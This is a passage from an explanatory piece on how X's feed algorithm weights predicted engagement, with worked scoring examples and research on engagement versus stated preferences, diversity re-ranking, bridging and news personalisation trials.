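A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that X considers an action important. According to an explanation in the code, reported by JOPR, the weights also account for how often people take each action, because a rare action needs a larger weight to affect the score at all. This may be why a block has only about half the weight of a mute, even though blocking is harsher. Nobody can work out X's priorities from the table without also knowing the typical probability of each action.

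Only the proportions between the weights affect the order, since doubling all of them would double every score, so a change in a single weight is easy to misread. In the code from early December, Mick found that the weight on "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" therefore counted as much as 86 predicted likes in August and 79 in December, so the penalty became slightly weaker relative to likes.

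The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted in 2023 that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already updated its published list once. In that period, according to CSMaP, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. By August 2026, one reply counted as much as ten likes. The two systems use different models, so the comparison shows that the settings changed, but not how much less replies affected the feed.

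### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights apply to the probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not to the likes and reports it has already received. Soon after the August release, users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X added a comment to the code on 14 August explaining how the weights apply, and stated that a report is on average over 1,000 times less likely than a like.

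Suppose that the average chance of a like is 5%. The average chance of a report is then below 0.005%. The like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts less than 0.00005 × 234 = 0.0117. On average, predicted reports therefore subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. If a report had the same weight as a like, with a minus sign, it would subtract at most 0.000025 and have almost no effect on the score. The headline claim of Antipov's article, that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like, needs the same qualification, which the article later gives, that an action's average effect also depends on how likely the action is.

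Past reports still matter indirectly, because the model learns from them. Antipov relays X's explanation that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reacting, and that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have less effect than its members hope. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

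Because the prediction is specific to each viewer, an unpopular author can keep a sympathetic audience while becoming invisible to people who would have complained. This protects the author from hostile strangers, but it also keeps people from seeing some of what they most object to, which is close to what Pariser feared.

### Two posts and one changed weight

In this example, a woman opens her feed and the system has to rank two posts. Post A is a photograph of the reopened town swimming pool. In Post B, somebody calls the pool's users spongers. The probabilities are invented, the weights are those of August 2026, and the example leaves out all other actions.

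| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 |
| Reply | 0.01 × 5 = 0.050 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.250 |
| Report | 0.0001 × −234 = −0.023 | 0.0004 × −234 = −0.094 |
| Score | 0.077 | 0.171 |

Post B scores much higher than Post A, although the woman is less than a third as likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. If an engineer halves the reply weight to 2.5, Post A ranks first, with a score of 0.052 to Post B's 0.046. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 2.63. Changing this one weight can therefore change which post the woman sees first, even if nobody at the company has read either post or has an opinion about the pool.

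The example also shows that the formula handles anger inconsistently. The post rises if the woman is likely to reply in anger but falls if she is likely to report it. With these weights, one predicted report cancels about 47 predicted replies, but post B has only one predicted report for every 125 predicted replies.

Large weights on rare actions also magnify small prediction errors. If the model wrongly estimated Post A's chance of a report at 4 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the score would drop from 0.077 to 0.006. The model needs a great many examples to tell such small probabilities apart, and it will have fewer for posts in a language with few speakers or on an unusual subject. An error of the same size in the predicted chance of a like would be too small to notice.

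The newspaper's comparison of council candidates would lose little in X's ranking from its low click rate, which was one in a hundred, against six in a hundred for an average post. If those clicks open an external link, which has a weight of 0.2, the shortfall of five percentage points lowers its score by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Two extra replies per thousand viewers would make up for that. The newspaper has a greater disadvantage in replies, because people seldom argue with a table of candidates' positions.

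Viewing time could raise the post's score. If the model predicted that a resident would spend 40 seconds on the post, this would add 0.16, almost as much as Post B's whole score. JOPR warns that the system may rescale its predictions first, so the sum is only a rough guide. Counting viewing time gives some credit for reading without reacting, but it gives the same credit for staring at a photograph of a car crash. Bookmarking, which lets a reader privately save a post to come back to, had a weight of zero in the December code that Mick read.

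### How companies arrive at their weights

Companies usually choose the weights with A/B tests. They show randomly assigned groups of users feeds ranked with different weights, then compare what the groups do. Platforms use such tests to find the rankings that best keep users coming back, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). An engineer may therefore raise the weight on replies because the test group opened the app more often, without anyone deciding that replies are good for users.

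Facebook made the best-known attempt to choose weights for a better reason. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", above all exchanges between friends and relatives, over videos and publishers' posts that people consumed passively. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, the ranking gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

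A long insult earned the same points as a long message of sympathy, because both counted as substantial comments. According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier and more sensational to suit the new ranking. Facebook later reduced some of these weights, and in 2020 cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero.

The 2018 change was reasonable, since people value talking with their friends. But whether a conversation was "meaningful" depended on its content, and Facebook could more easily count its length and number of participants. Authors also adapt to what a company counts, so a weight that identified good conversations when nobody knew about it may stop doing so once publishers write posts to get comments.

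### What people react to and what they want

Engagement ranking rests on the assumption that people react to posts they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers used Twitter's API to get the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged both sets, mixed together in random order. They rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see such tweets. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards their political opponents, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

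The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance. They give the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary within the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
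| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the choice of weights. Over all subjects, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the newest tweets, so engagement has some value as a guide, but on politics they liked it less. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so an A/B test on time spent would have favoured it anyway. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that a company would want its users in a good mood, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

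Comparing the two feeds partly separates the algorithm's influence from users' own choices, because if people simply follow angry accounts, both feeds should be angry. But the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts users didn't follow, so the audit tested Twitter's whole system and cannot show how much of the difference came from the weights. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one at a time, which people rarely do while scrolling. When Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' content instead, the results were similar, so the findings about anger and hostility do not depend only on the participants' own sensitivities.

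In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated which kind of engagement was responsible. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Each participant filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and the researchers compared the values expressed in the posts with those each participant reported.

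Posts from followed accounts matched people's values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch arose mainly with replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to posts that offended them, and the system then showed them more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. Epstein's own account to 404 Media is narrower and supports a more specific remedy because it attributes the problem to replies.

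A small share of interactions can account for much of a weighted sum. Suppose the 93.2% of interactions that were not replies had all been likes. With the August 2026 weights, for every 100 interactions, replies would contribute 6.8 × 5 = 34 points and likes would contribute 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so replies would supply about 42% of the total.

The loop was strongest among Democrats, who often answered posts that conflicted with their values and then received more of them. Epstein declined to say why. X may have carried more right-wing material, which would give Democrats more to object to, or Democrats may be more willing to argue with what they dislike. Under the first explanation, the difference depends on what was on the platform in late 2024 and could reverse if the mix of posts changed. The study observed people's feeds without altering them, so it cannot prove that a lower reply weight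 would have broken the loop. X could easily test this by lowering the weight for randomly chosen users.

People can also want to see posts that conflict with their values. A woman who cares about tolerance may want to know what an intolerant candidate is proposing, and may think it her duty to answer him. Under Helberger's deliberative model, a feed that never produced such an exchange would be failing. But the ranking has no way to distinguish a reply she is glad to have written from one she soon regrets.

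### X's attempts to repair the reply signal

X has accepted part of this criticism. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study by saying that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He said that X had given the prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, in July 2026, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media quotes no figures to support the claimed reduction. By JOPR's reading of the code, the boost for original posts is fourfold rather than 15-fold, because X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other.

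If the photograph of the swimming pool came from somebody whom the woman follows and who follows her back, its reply term would rise from 0.05 to 0.20 and its score to 0.227. It would then overtake the stranger's insult, which would stay at 0.171. Very little would change for a person who mostly follows newspapers and public bodies, which seldom follow anyone back. But if a friend had posted the insult, its score would rise to 0.92. The change therefore favours quarrels among acquaintances over quarrels with strangers. Quarrels among acquaintances may well be milder, but the formula has no term for how hostile a quarrel is.

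As a later fix, according to Mick, X introduced labels in November 2026 that Grok assigns to posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says the ranking ignores the predicted replies of a post with the reply label. Post B would then lose 0.25 points and end up below zero. By early December, X was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but one switch was missing from the public code, so Mick could only infer that the rule was in force.

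This approach is more precise than lowering the weight for everybody, which would also hurt good discussions, but it depends on accurate labels. "Does anyone know whether the bridge is open?" invites replies as openly as bait does, but during a flood people post it because they need the answer. A platform should find out how often Grok confuses such questions with bait before removing the largest part of a post's score.

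The Tom's Guide article *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on 20 October that Musk had announced two changes intended to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The December code still gave likes a positive weight and a reply to a mutual follower's post a weight of 20, so predicted engagement remains part of the score.

### Asking people what they want

A company could ask people directly about the posts they see. X already has a slot for surveys, which JOPR found to be the twelfth position in the feed. But very few people answer. If a post has 2,000 viewers and the platform asks one in a thousand of them, a 10% response rate would give it 0.2 answers on average. The platform therefore has to train a model on answers about other posts to predict what a given viewer would say about this one.

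The predicted survey answer can be added to the same formula as the other signals. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the woman would say she wants more posts like the photograph (Post A) and a 30% chance that she would say so of the insult (Post B). If that answer has a weight of 0.5, Post A scores 0.077 + 0.30 = 0.377 and Post B scores 0.171 + 0.15 = 0.321. Any weight above about 0.32 would put the photograph first. The company still has to choose the weight, and if it does so by testing which value keeps people on the app longest, the survey may have hardly any influence.

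Survey answers also have faults. People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them, and some will give the answer that sounds respectable. A man may say he wants foreign news because he would like to be the kind of person who reads it. Pariser would say that this answer reflects the man's aspirational self and should be considered, but a designer should still expect him to scroll past much of the foreign news he is shown.

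Computer scientists have proposed ways of combining the two kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method, developed by Milli and others, that uses passive engagement only as far as it agrees with, and helps predict, what users say they want. Another proposed method would use people's return visits, instead of what they did at the time, to estimate whether a recommendation was of lasting use to them. This would penalise a post that holds someone's attention for an hour and leaves them disgusted with the app. But people also return out of compulsion, which is the European Commission's complaint about TikTok, so return visits are a doubtful measure of satisfaction for the users who may most need protection.

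### What happens when people get what they ask for

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and made people happier.

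Most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The simulated feed also contained less abuse of the reader's own camp, but about as much abuse of the opponents as before. People wanted less hostility towards their own side and did not much mind the rest. A liberal in Helberger's sense could accept this as the users' decision, while a deliberative democrat would consider the new feed more pleasant but less useful.

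This result might not carry over to a real platform. There were only 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement, so they may have included few courteous tweets by opponents. Research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the reverse for race and religion: ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own group than ranking by engagement did. This may be because people are embarrassed by a bias towards their own race when they stop to think, but stand by a preference for their own party.

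A small change removed most of the problem in the simulation. Many tweets had the same score because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead favoured tied tweets without hostility towards the other side, such hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. Participants still received tweets they had said they wanted. The researchers applied their own standard only to choose between tweets that participants had rated equally, so it is hard to call the change paternalistic.

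### Ranking by chosen values

A platform could ask people what they care about instead of asking about individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for X, using Schwartz's 19 values. A large language model labels the values that each post expresses. Users set how strongly each value raises or lowers a post, or the system derives those settings from a questionnaire. The system then combines the labels and settings into a score. X's own formula is similar, but it weights predicted actions, and engineers choose the weights.

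They chose Schwartz's theory partly because it describes which values conflict, such as achievement and caring. Someone who sets every value to the maximum has not expressed a preference, and showing the conflicts makes it easier for people to see what they give up with each choice.

In one experiment, a questionnaire determined the value settings for 141 people. In another, 250 people adjusted the controls themselves and watched their feed change. Each person then saw two versions of their own X feed, one ordered by their values and one in X's order, and had to say which was which. People could tell them apart, though less reliably when they had combined several values. This decline in accuracy levelled off as the combinations became more complicated.

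The researchers also compared 188 re-ranked feeds with the originals, using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and opposite rankings score −1. The average was 0.06, which means that if there are no ties, the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. If X's order had already reflected what these people say they value, the average should have been much higher.

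Recognising a feed is a modest test. It shows that the controls have an effect people can perceive, which many social media settings lack, but a person may recognise a feed built on their values and still find it dull after a week. The system also reorders only the posts that X has already put in the feed, so it can't recover what retrieval missed. Running a language model over every candidate post also costs money. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence that demoting posts with anti-democratic attitudes had no measurable effect on engagement. Replacing the whole order is a much larger intervention, and a company would have reason to expect a larger effect.

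Value ranking handles plain information poorly. "Polling stations close at ten" expresses hardly any of the 19 values, so it would score close to zero for everybody and rank below a stirring post about the importance of voting. The comparison of council candidates would score little higher. A platform that adopted value ranking would need to provide separately for facts that people need whatever their values, and Kurtulmus's argument about equal opportunity for knowledge would apply to such facts.

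Epstein, who worked on both value studies, told 404 Media that feeds aligned with people's values could become "value echo chambers", a prospect he called scary. He also guessed, though he said he had no data, that many people would choose a range of views if asked before they began to scroll. The simulation with 20 tweets gives some reason to doubt this, but its participants judged tweets one by one, and nobody asked them what mixture they wanted.

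That difference in the question may matter. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants distinguished between what draws engagement and what an ideal feed should prioritize. They judged a feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. Weighting posts separately cannot fully express such a preference. For example, ten articles about the same trial may each deserve a high score, but a reader who has finished nine of them has little use for the tenth.

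## Adjusting the ranked list for diversity and fair exposure

Scoring posts one at a time can fill a feed with articles about the same trial and give most of the attention to posts that are already popular. Designers deal with both problems by re-ranking, but each correction moves down posts that would otherwise have ranked higher.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

*Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, 2020) defines popularity bias as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. The bias can begin with luck. Suppose two posts are equally good, and each viewer has a 5% chance of liking either one. By chance, the first 200 viewers of each give post A 12 likes and post B eight, so the system ranks A first. Of the next 1,000 people who open the feed, 900 see the top post and 300 reach the second. A gains 45 likes and B gains 15, so A's lead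 grows from four likes to 34.

Dividing likes by views removes part of the error. A's rate has fallen from 6% to 5.2% and B's has risen from 4% to 4.6%, which is better evidence that the posts are alike. But A still ranks first, and it will keep getting three times as many views as B until the rates cross. People may also like a post because others have liked it, so A's early lead may be raising its rate.

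De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that the reward for early reactions also explains why some people use click farms and bots. They add that perfect predictions would not make exposure fair. If A's true rate were 5.1% and B's 5.0%, a perfect model would always put A first, and A would get three times the views for being 2% better. Improving the model cannot fix this, because readers would still look mostly at the top of the list.

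Abdollahpouri measures the bias separately for readers and for suppliers of the items. For a reader, he compares the mix of popular and obscure items in her history with the mix in her recommendations. If national newspapers make up 30% of what a woman reads but 80% of what the system recommends to her, it serves her badly. A man who reads only national newspapers would not notice any bias. For suppliers, he compares their share of past use with their share of recommendations, so local papers with 20% of the reading but 8% of the recommendations are losing out.

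Using data on films and music, he found that the usual measures are often misleading about how well a correction works for either group. For example, a system could recommend each of 1,000 obscure songs once, which would greatly increase the number of different songs it recommends but bring the musicians almost no listeners. His own measure for suppliers also has a weakness, because their past share of the audience depends partly on how often earlier versions of the system recommended them.

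### Limiting repeats and discounting strangers

X multiplies down the scores of an author's second and later posts. JOPR gives the multipliers as 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and 0.34, falling towards 0.25. They fit the formula

*m* = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where *k* is the number of the author's posts that the system has already counted. Antipov describes the same settings as a decay of 0.5 with a minimum of 0.25, which could suggest that the second post keeps half its score. In the formula, only the part above the minimum halves each time.

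If a news agency has eight posts that would each score 10, their scores become 10, 6.25, 4.38, 3.44 and so on down to 2.56. Where other authors' posts score 5, two of the agency's posts stay ahead of them and six fall behind. The correction takes little computation and doesn't depend on what any post contains. It therefore treats a local reporter's eight updates on a flood the same way as a comedian's eight jokes, although a reader may need the latest update most.

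An author can avoid much of the penalty by spacing out posts. The penalty lowers scores only for posts in the same batch, according to *X published the real rules of reach* by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026). An organisation can also divide its output among several accounts.

The system multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, so the post has to score more than a third higher than a followed account's to rank above it. JOPR found that the August 2026 code applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts from followed accounts, but not to their original posts. A friend's repost of the village's flood warning therefore gets a reduced score, even though her judgement may be the best evidence that the warning matters to her followers.

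The discount on strangers' posts gives readers more from the accounts they chose to follow. But like Meta's limits on political posts, it favours authors who already have many followers, so it adds to popularity bias. X's code also contains a much smaller multiplier, 0.00001, for new users. It would remove almost all strangers' posts from their feeds until the system had more data on them, but X leaves it off by default.

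### Keeping a place for little-seen posts

X can partly offset this discount on strangers' posts by lifting one little-seen post by a small author. Antipov adds that the post must be less than 24 hours old and that some settings vary between experimental groups, so not every eligible post has the same chance. In a feed of 35 posts, the lifted post takes up at most one place, or about 3% of the total. JOPR lists the discount as a later step than the lift. If nothing else in the code compensates, the lifted post then loses a quarter of its score and ranks lower than intended.

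The system also needs a way to choose which new post to try. One option in X's code, off by default, is a "multi-armed bandit", a method that balances showing posts that have done well against testing posts with little data. If one post has one like from ten views and another has ten likes from 100, both have a rate of 10%, but the first post's true rate could plausibly be 2% or 30%. The method draws a plausible rate at random for each post and shows the post with the highest draw. Posts with uncertain rates produce more high draws, so they get trials until enough people have ignored them.

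Platforms could also reserve places for information that people need. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Pluralism of News and Information in Curation and Indexing Algorithms* (2023) recommends prioritising credible official sources on vital matters such as public health and elections. It also recommends that any legal duty to promote particular content be narrow, because of the risks to free expression and media pluralism. An election office's list of polling stations would easily qualify for priority, but a local newspaper's comparison of council candidates probably would not, since a newspaper is not an official source.

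### Choosing a varied set

A limit on repeats by one author does not prevent repetition when ten authors cover the same trial. To address this, X's code has a step based on a determinantal point process (DPP), a method for choosing a set of high-scoring items that differ from one another. Each post can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its score and whose direction depends on its content. Two long arrows mark out a large area if they are at right angles, but only a thin sliver if they point almost the same way. The method favours sets of arrows that mark out a lot of space.

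For two posts, the area is the product of the two scores and √(1 − *s*²), where *s* is the posts' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one report on the trial scores 10, another scores 9, and a photograph of the new swimming pool scores 6. The similarity is 0.95 between the two reports and 0.1 between the first report and the photograph.

- Both reports: 10 × 9 × 0.31 = 28
- First report and photograph: 10 × 6 × 0.99 = 60

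The photograph is placed second, although the other report has a much higher score. The reader gets a different subject, but one with lower predicted interest. X sets this balance with a number between 0 (rank only by variety) and 1 (rank only by score), and the published value is 0.65.

Antipov and JOPR disagree about the final order. Antipov writes that the step rearranges posts so that neighbours are less alike. In JOPR's account, it only chooses which posts to keep and then sorts them by their original scores, so two similar posts could still appear together if both are kept. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale described the step as experimental in the May 2026 release, so it may not have applied to every user. The advertising module can then change the order again by moving ordinary posts to put suitable ones next to advertisements.

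The method's weak point is how it measures similarity. Articles for and against closing the town library share a subject, most of their vocabulary and many of their readers. Software that compares posts on those grounds may treat one as a near-duplicate of the other and replace it with a recipe, which would give the feed more subjects but fewer opinions.

*Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) proposes a recommender that looks for articles on a subject the reader has recently followed but with a different political leaning, which the paper calls "pointed diversity". For example, someone who had read an argument for closing a library would be offered one against it. The paper acknowledges that readers respond differently to opposing views, so the right amount for one person may annoy another.

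### Giving each post a fair share of views

Even in a varied set, one post has to come first. Many proposals for fair exposure therefore work across a large number of feeds, giving posts views in proportion to their appeal. Suppose 5.1% of readers who see post A like it, 5.0% of those who see post B like it, and 90% of readers see the first place while 30% see the second. A should then come first in about 51 feeds out of 100 and B in the other 49. Because the posts are nearly equal in appeal, likes would fall only from 6.09 per 100 readers, if A always came first, to 6.06, or half a percent.

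The rule helps much less when an item draws few clicks. The comparison of council candidates got one click for every six that an average post got. In second place, it would already get a third as many views as the post above it, which is more than the sixth that its clicks would justify. Proportional exposure gives it nothing extra because the rule measures merit by clicks.

A company could instead guarantee a group a minimum share, for example by giving local newspapers at least 10% of news slots. It would then have to define the group, justify the number and choose the period over which the minimum applies. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish fairness at every step from fairness over time. If the minimum applied to every feed, a feed with ten news items would need at least one local story, even on a day when nothing had happened locally. If it applied over a month, the platform could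 show few local stories in a quiet week and several before an election.

De Pasquale and colleagues prefer the longer period because a single correction leaves in place the feedback that produced the inequality, so the gap can open again. They also dispute that fairness must reduce engagement in the long run, because creators who never find an audience leave and readers may tire of a narrower choice. Their argument is theoretical, and a platform would have to run a long experiment to learn how large the benefit is. A company could also meet a monthly average while evading its purpose, by showing local stories at four in the morning or to people who live 300 miles away.

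Abdollahpouri's preferred correction re-ranks each person's list until the share of popular items matches the share in that person's history. In his tests, this benefited both readers and suppliers. A reader who mostly reads small publications would get more of them, but a reader whose feed has only ever contained national newspapers would keep getting those, even if they might have liked something else.

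### Approval from both sides

All of these rules count one person's approval the same as another's. Bridging gives more credit to items that people from opposing groups both approve of. In a town where 80% of users support the mayor and 20% oppose her, two posts might get these reactions:

| | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Approval overall | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
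| A joke about the opposition | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| A plan of the new bus routes | 55% | 50% | 54% | 50% |

Ranking by ordinary popularity puts the joke first. A simple bridging rule, which ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it less, puts the bus plan first and prevents the larger group from deciding the whole ranking.

X uses a version of bridging in Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context. Nobody has to declare a political side. The software infers positions from past ratings, using a model of roughly this form:

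rating = average + reader's leniency + note's helpfulness + (reader's position × note's position)

If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its good ratings, so the helpfulness term stays low. When readers at both ends rate a note highly, fitting those ratings requires a high helpfulness value, and X shows the note to everyone.

Bridging is clearly useful where readers want information that both sides can trust. Applied to a whole feed, it would disadvantage people whom only one side supports, even when they are right. A tenant who complains that the council ignored flooding on her estate could be in that position, and abolitionists and suffragettes would have scored badly for decades. Bridging would also rank a true statement that one side rejects below a bland one that nobody minds. Agonists, who want political conflict out in the open, would object to bridging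 in principle. A designer could limit these problems by using bridging to fill only some positions in the feed and other rules to fill the rest.

### Five measures of diversity in the news

Designers need a measure to tell whether these adjustments have made a feed more diverse, and which measure they should use depends on what the diversity is meant to achieve. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed metrics based on Helberger's models of democracy. A later framework, RADio, expresses each metric as a distance between two distributions and gives more weight to items near the top of the list.

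| Metric | What it compares | What the models would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Subjects in the feed and in the person's reading history | Liberal: a close match |
| Fragmentation | The news stories that different people receive | Participatory and deliberative: small differences. Liberal: large ones are acceptable |
| Activation | Emotional intensity of the feed and of the available articles | Deliberative: a calm feed. Participatory: some emotion. Critical: a good deal |
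| Representation | Shares of viewpoints or parties in the feed and among the available articles | Participatory: shares as in society. Deliberative: equal shares. Critical: extra room for marginal views |
| Alternative voices | Presence of people from minorities in the feed and among the available articles | Critical: a strong presence. Participatory: a fair one |

The same selection can score well on one metric and badly on another. If an editor sends everybody the same balanced selection, each person's reading becomes more varied and different people's reading becomes more alike. This reduces fragmentation, which a deliberative democrat would welcome, but worsens calibration for anyone with unusual interests. A single diversity score that averaged the two would hide this trade-off.

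*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) used an updated version of RADio to evaluate a recommender that varies the frames of the articles it recommends. A frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject, such as immigration as a question of wages or of border security. Varying the frames also increased the variety of news categories and improved several of the RADio scores, but the recommendations matched each reader's interests slightly less well. The experiment used stored data, so it did not test whether people would read the recommended articles.

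### A worked example with three parties

Suppose that 50% of the available political articles are about party A, 30% about party B and 20% about party C, but the shares in the feed are 70%, 20% and 10%. RADio can compare the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit (with base-2 logarithms) for distributions that don't overlap.

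The calculation first averages the two distributions, which gives 60%, 25% and 15%. It then measures how far each of the originals is from that average:

- Pool: 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.15) = 0.030
- Feed: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) = 0.033

The divergence is the mean of the two results, about 0.03 bits.

Party C has lost half of its share, yet the divergence is only 0.03, which looks harmless on a scale that ends at 1. A feed split evenly between A and B, with nothing about C, would have a divergence of only 0.12. You also can't tell from the divergence which party gained. Anyone who sets a limit for this metric should first calculate the scores for a few familiar cases.

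Chance could also explain the divergence in one person's feed. If a feed's ten political articles were drawn at random from the pool, the divergence would average about 0.04, which is more than in the example. But if 100,000 feeds together have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, chance is no longer a believable explanation.

### Whether the pool is the right reference

The comparison uses the pool of available articles as the standard for a fair feed. But Party A may have half of those articles because it has the largest press office, or because its leader is on trial. A feed that matched the pool exactly would score a perfect 0 and reproduce that imbalance. The feed in the example has a divergence of 0.03 from the pool but 0.11 from equal shares for the three parties, a standard that a deliberative democrat might prefer.

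The results of the last election are another possible reference. They reflect what citizens chose, which suits the participatory model, but they favour established parties and leave out movements that began after the vote. Opinion polls are more recent but less reliable, and neither polls nor election results exist for most local disputes.

The result also depends on the stage at which the auditor takes the pool. If retrieval has already dropped most articles about party C, comparing the feed with the retrieved candidates will not show the loss. Comparing it with everything posted would, though it would not reveal gaps in what was posted. Any one of these references would be hard to defend as the only correct one, so an auditor should publish results for several and explain what each leaves out.

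### What happened when newspapers tried it

The most detailed recent test took place at *Aftenposten*, Norway's leading national newspaper. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*. It involved about 58,000 subscribers over 34 days from November 2023, and some of the researchers work for the newspaper's owner, Schibsted. Editors placed the first four articles and a few others on the front page by hand, and software filled the remaining positions from a pool the editors chose. For half of the subscribers, the software ranked articles by popularity, recency and past performance. For the other half, a prediction of each reader's interest made up 20% of the score. The experiment tested personalisation within editorial limits and measured diversity as one of the outcomes, but did not try to maximise it.

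| | Without personalisation | With 20% personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per subscriber | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per subscriber | 11.79 | 11.92 |
| Clicks per article seen | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Share of a clicked article read | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Seconds spent on a clicked article | 103 | 105 |
| Inequality between sections shown (Gini index) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Inequality between sections clicked (Gini index) | 0.552 | 0.542 |

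The click rate rose by 14.6%, mainly because people scrolled past fewer articles. They opened only 1.2% more articles and read about as much of each. The Gini index, which is 0 when every section gets the same share, fell slightly, so sections had more equal shares of the personalised front page. This is evidence against the fear that any personalisation must narrow what people see, but it covers only modest personalisation on a page where editors still controlled the top positions and the pool of articles. *Aftenposten* has kept the system.

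A recommender can spread exposure more evenly across sections without showing a wider variety of views, and the more even spread can reduce exposure for sections that matter for civic life. In the same experiment, personalisation moved Oslo news from the third most shown section to the eighth. Politics fell from ninth place to outside the top ten, while football entered it. The commentary and debate sections both moved up, so the change was not simply from serious to light. A Gini index cannot distinguish between these shifts because it counts a gain for football the same as a gain for politics.

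Holzleitner and colleagues summarise an older Dutch trial, which a financial newspaper ran for ten days in 2019. Some of the trial's about 1,100 readers received recommendations that favoured newer articles, because the paper's editors valued a lively selection. The recommendations became more varied and more surprising, and their accuracy did not change significantly. With so few readers, the trial could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy.

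Trials that vary political viewpoints are harder to arrange, since most researchers have no news service of their own. POPROX, an American research platform meant to fill that gap, has sent personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles since January 2025 to subscribers who have agreed to take part in experiments (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025). *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a plan to use POPROX to test lists that vary in several respects at once, with a weekly survey on topics such as fatigue with political news. It warns that maximising diversity may backfire when people meet views they oppose. A newsletter from a single agency can show how readers respond to variety in subject, tone and frame, but it reveals less about how they respond to rival publishers.

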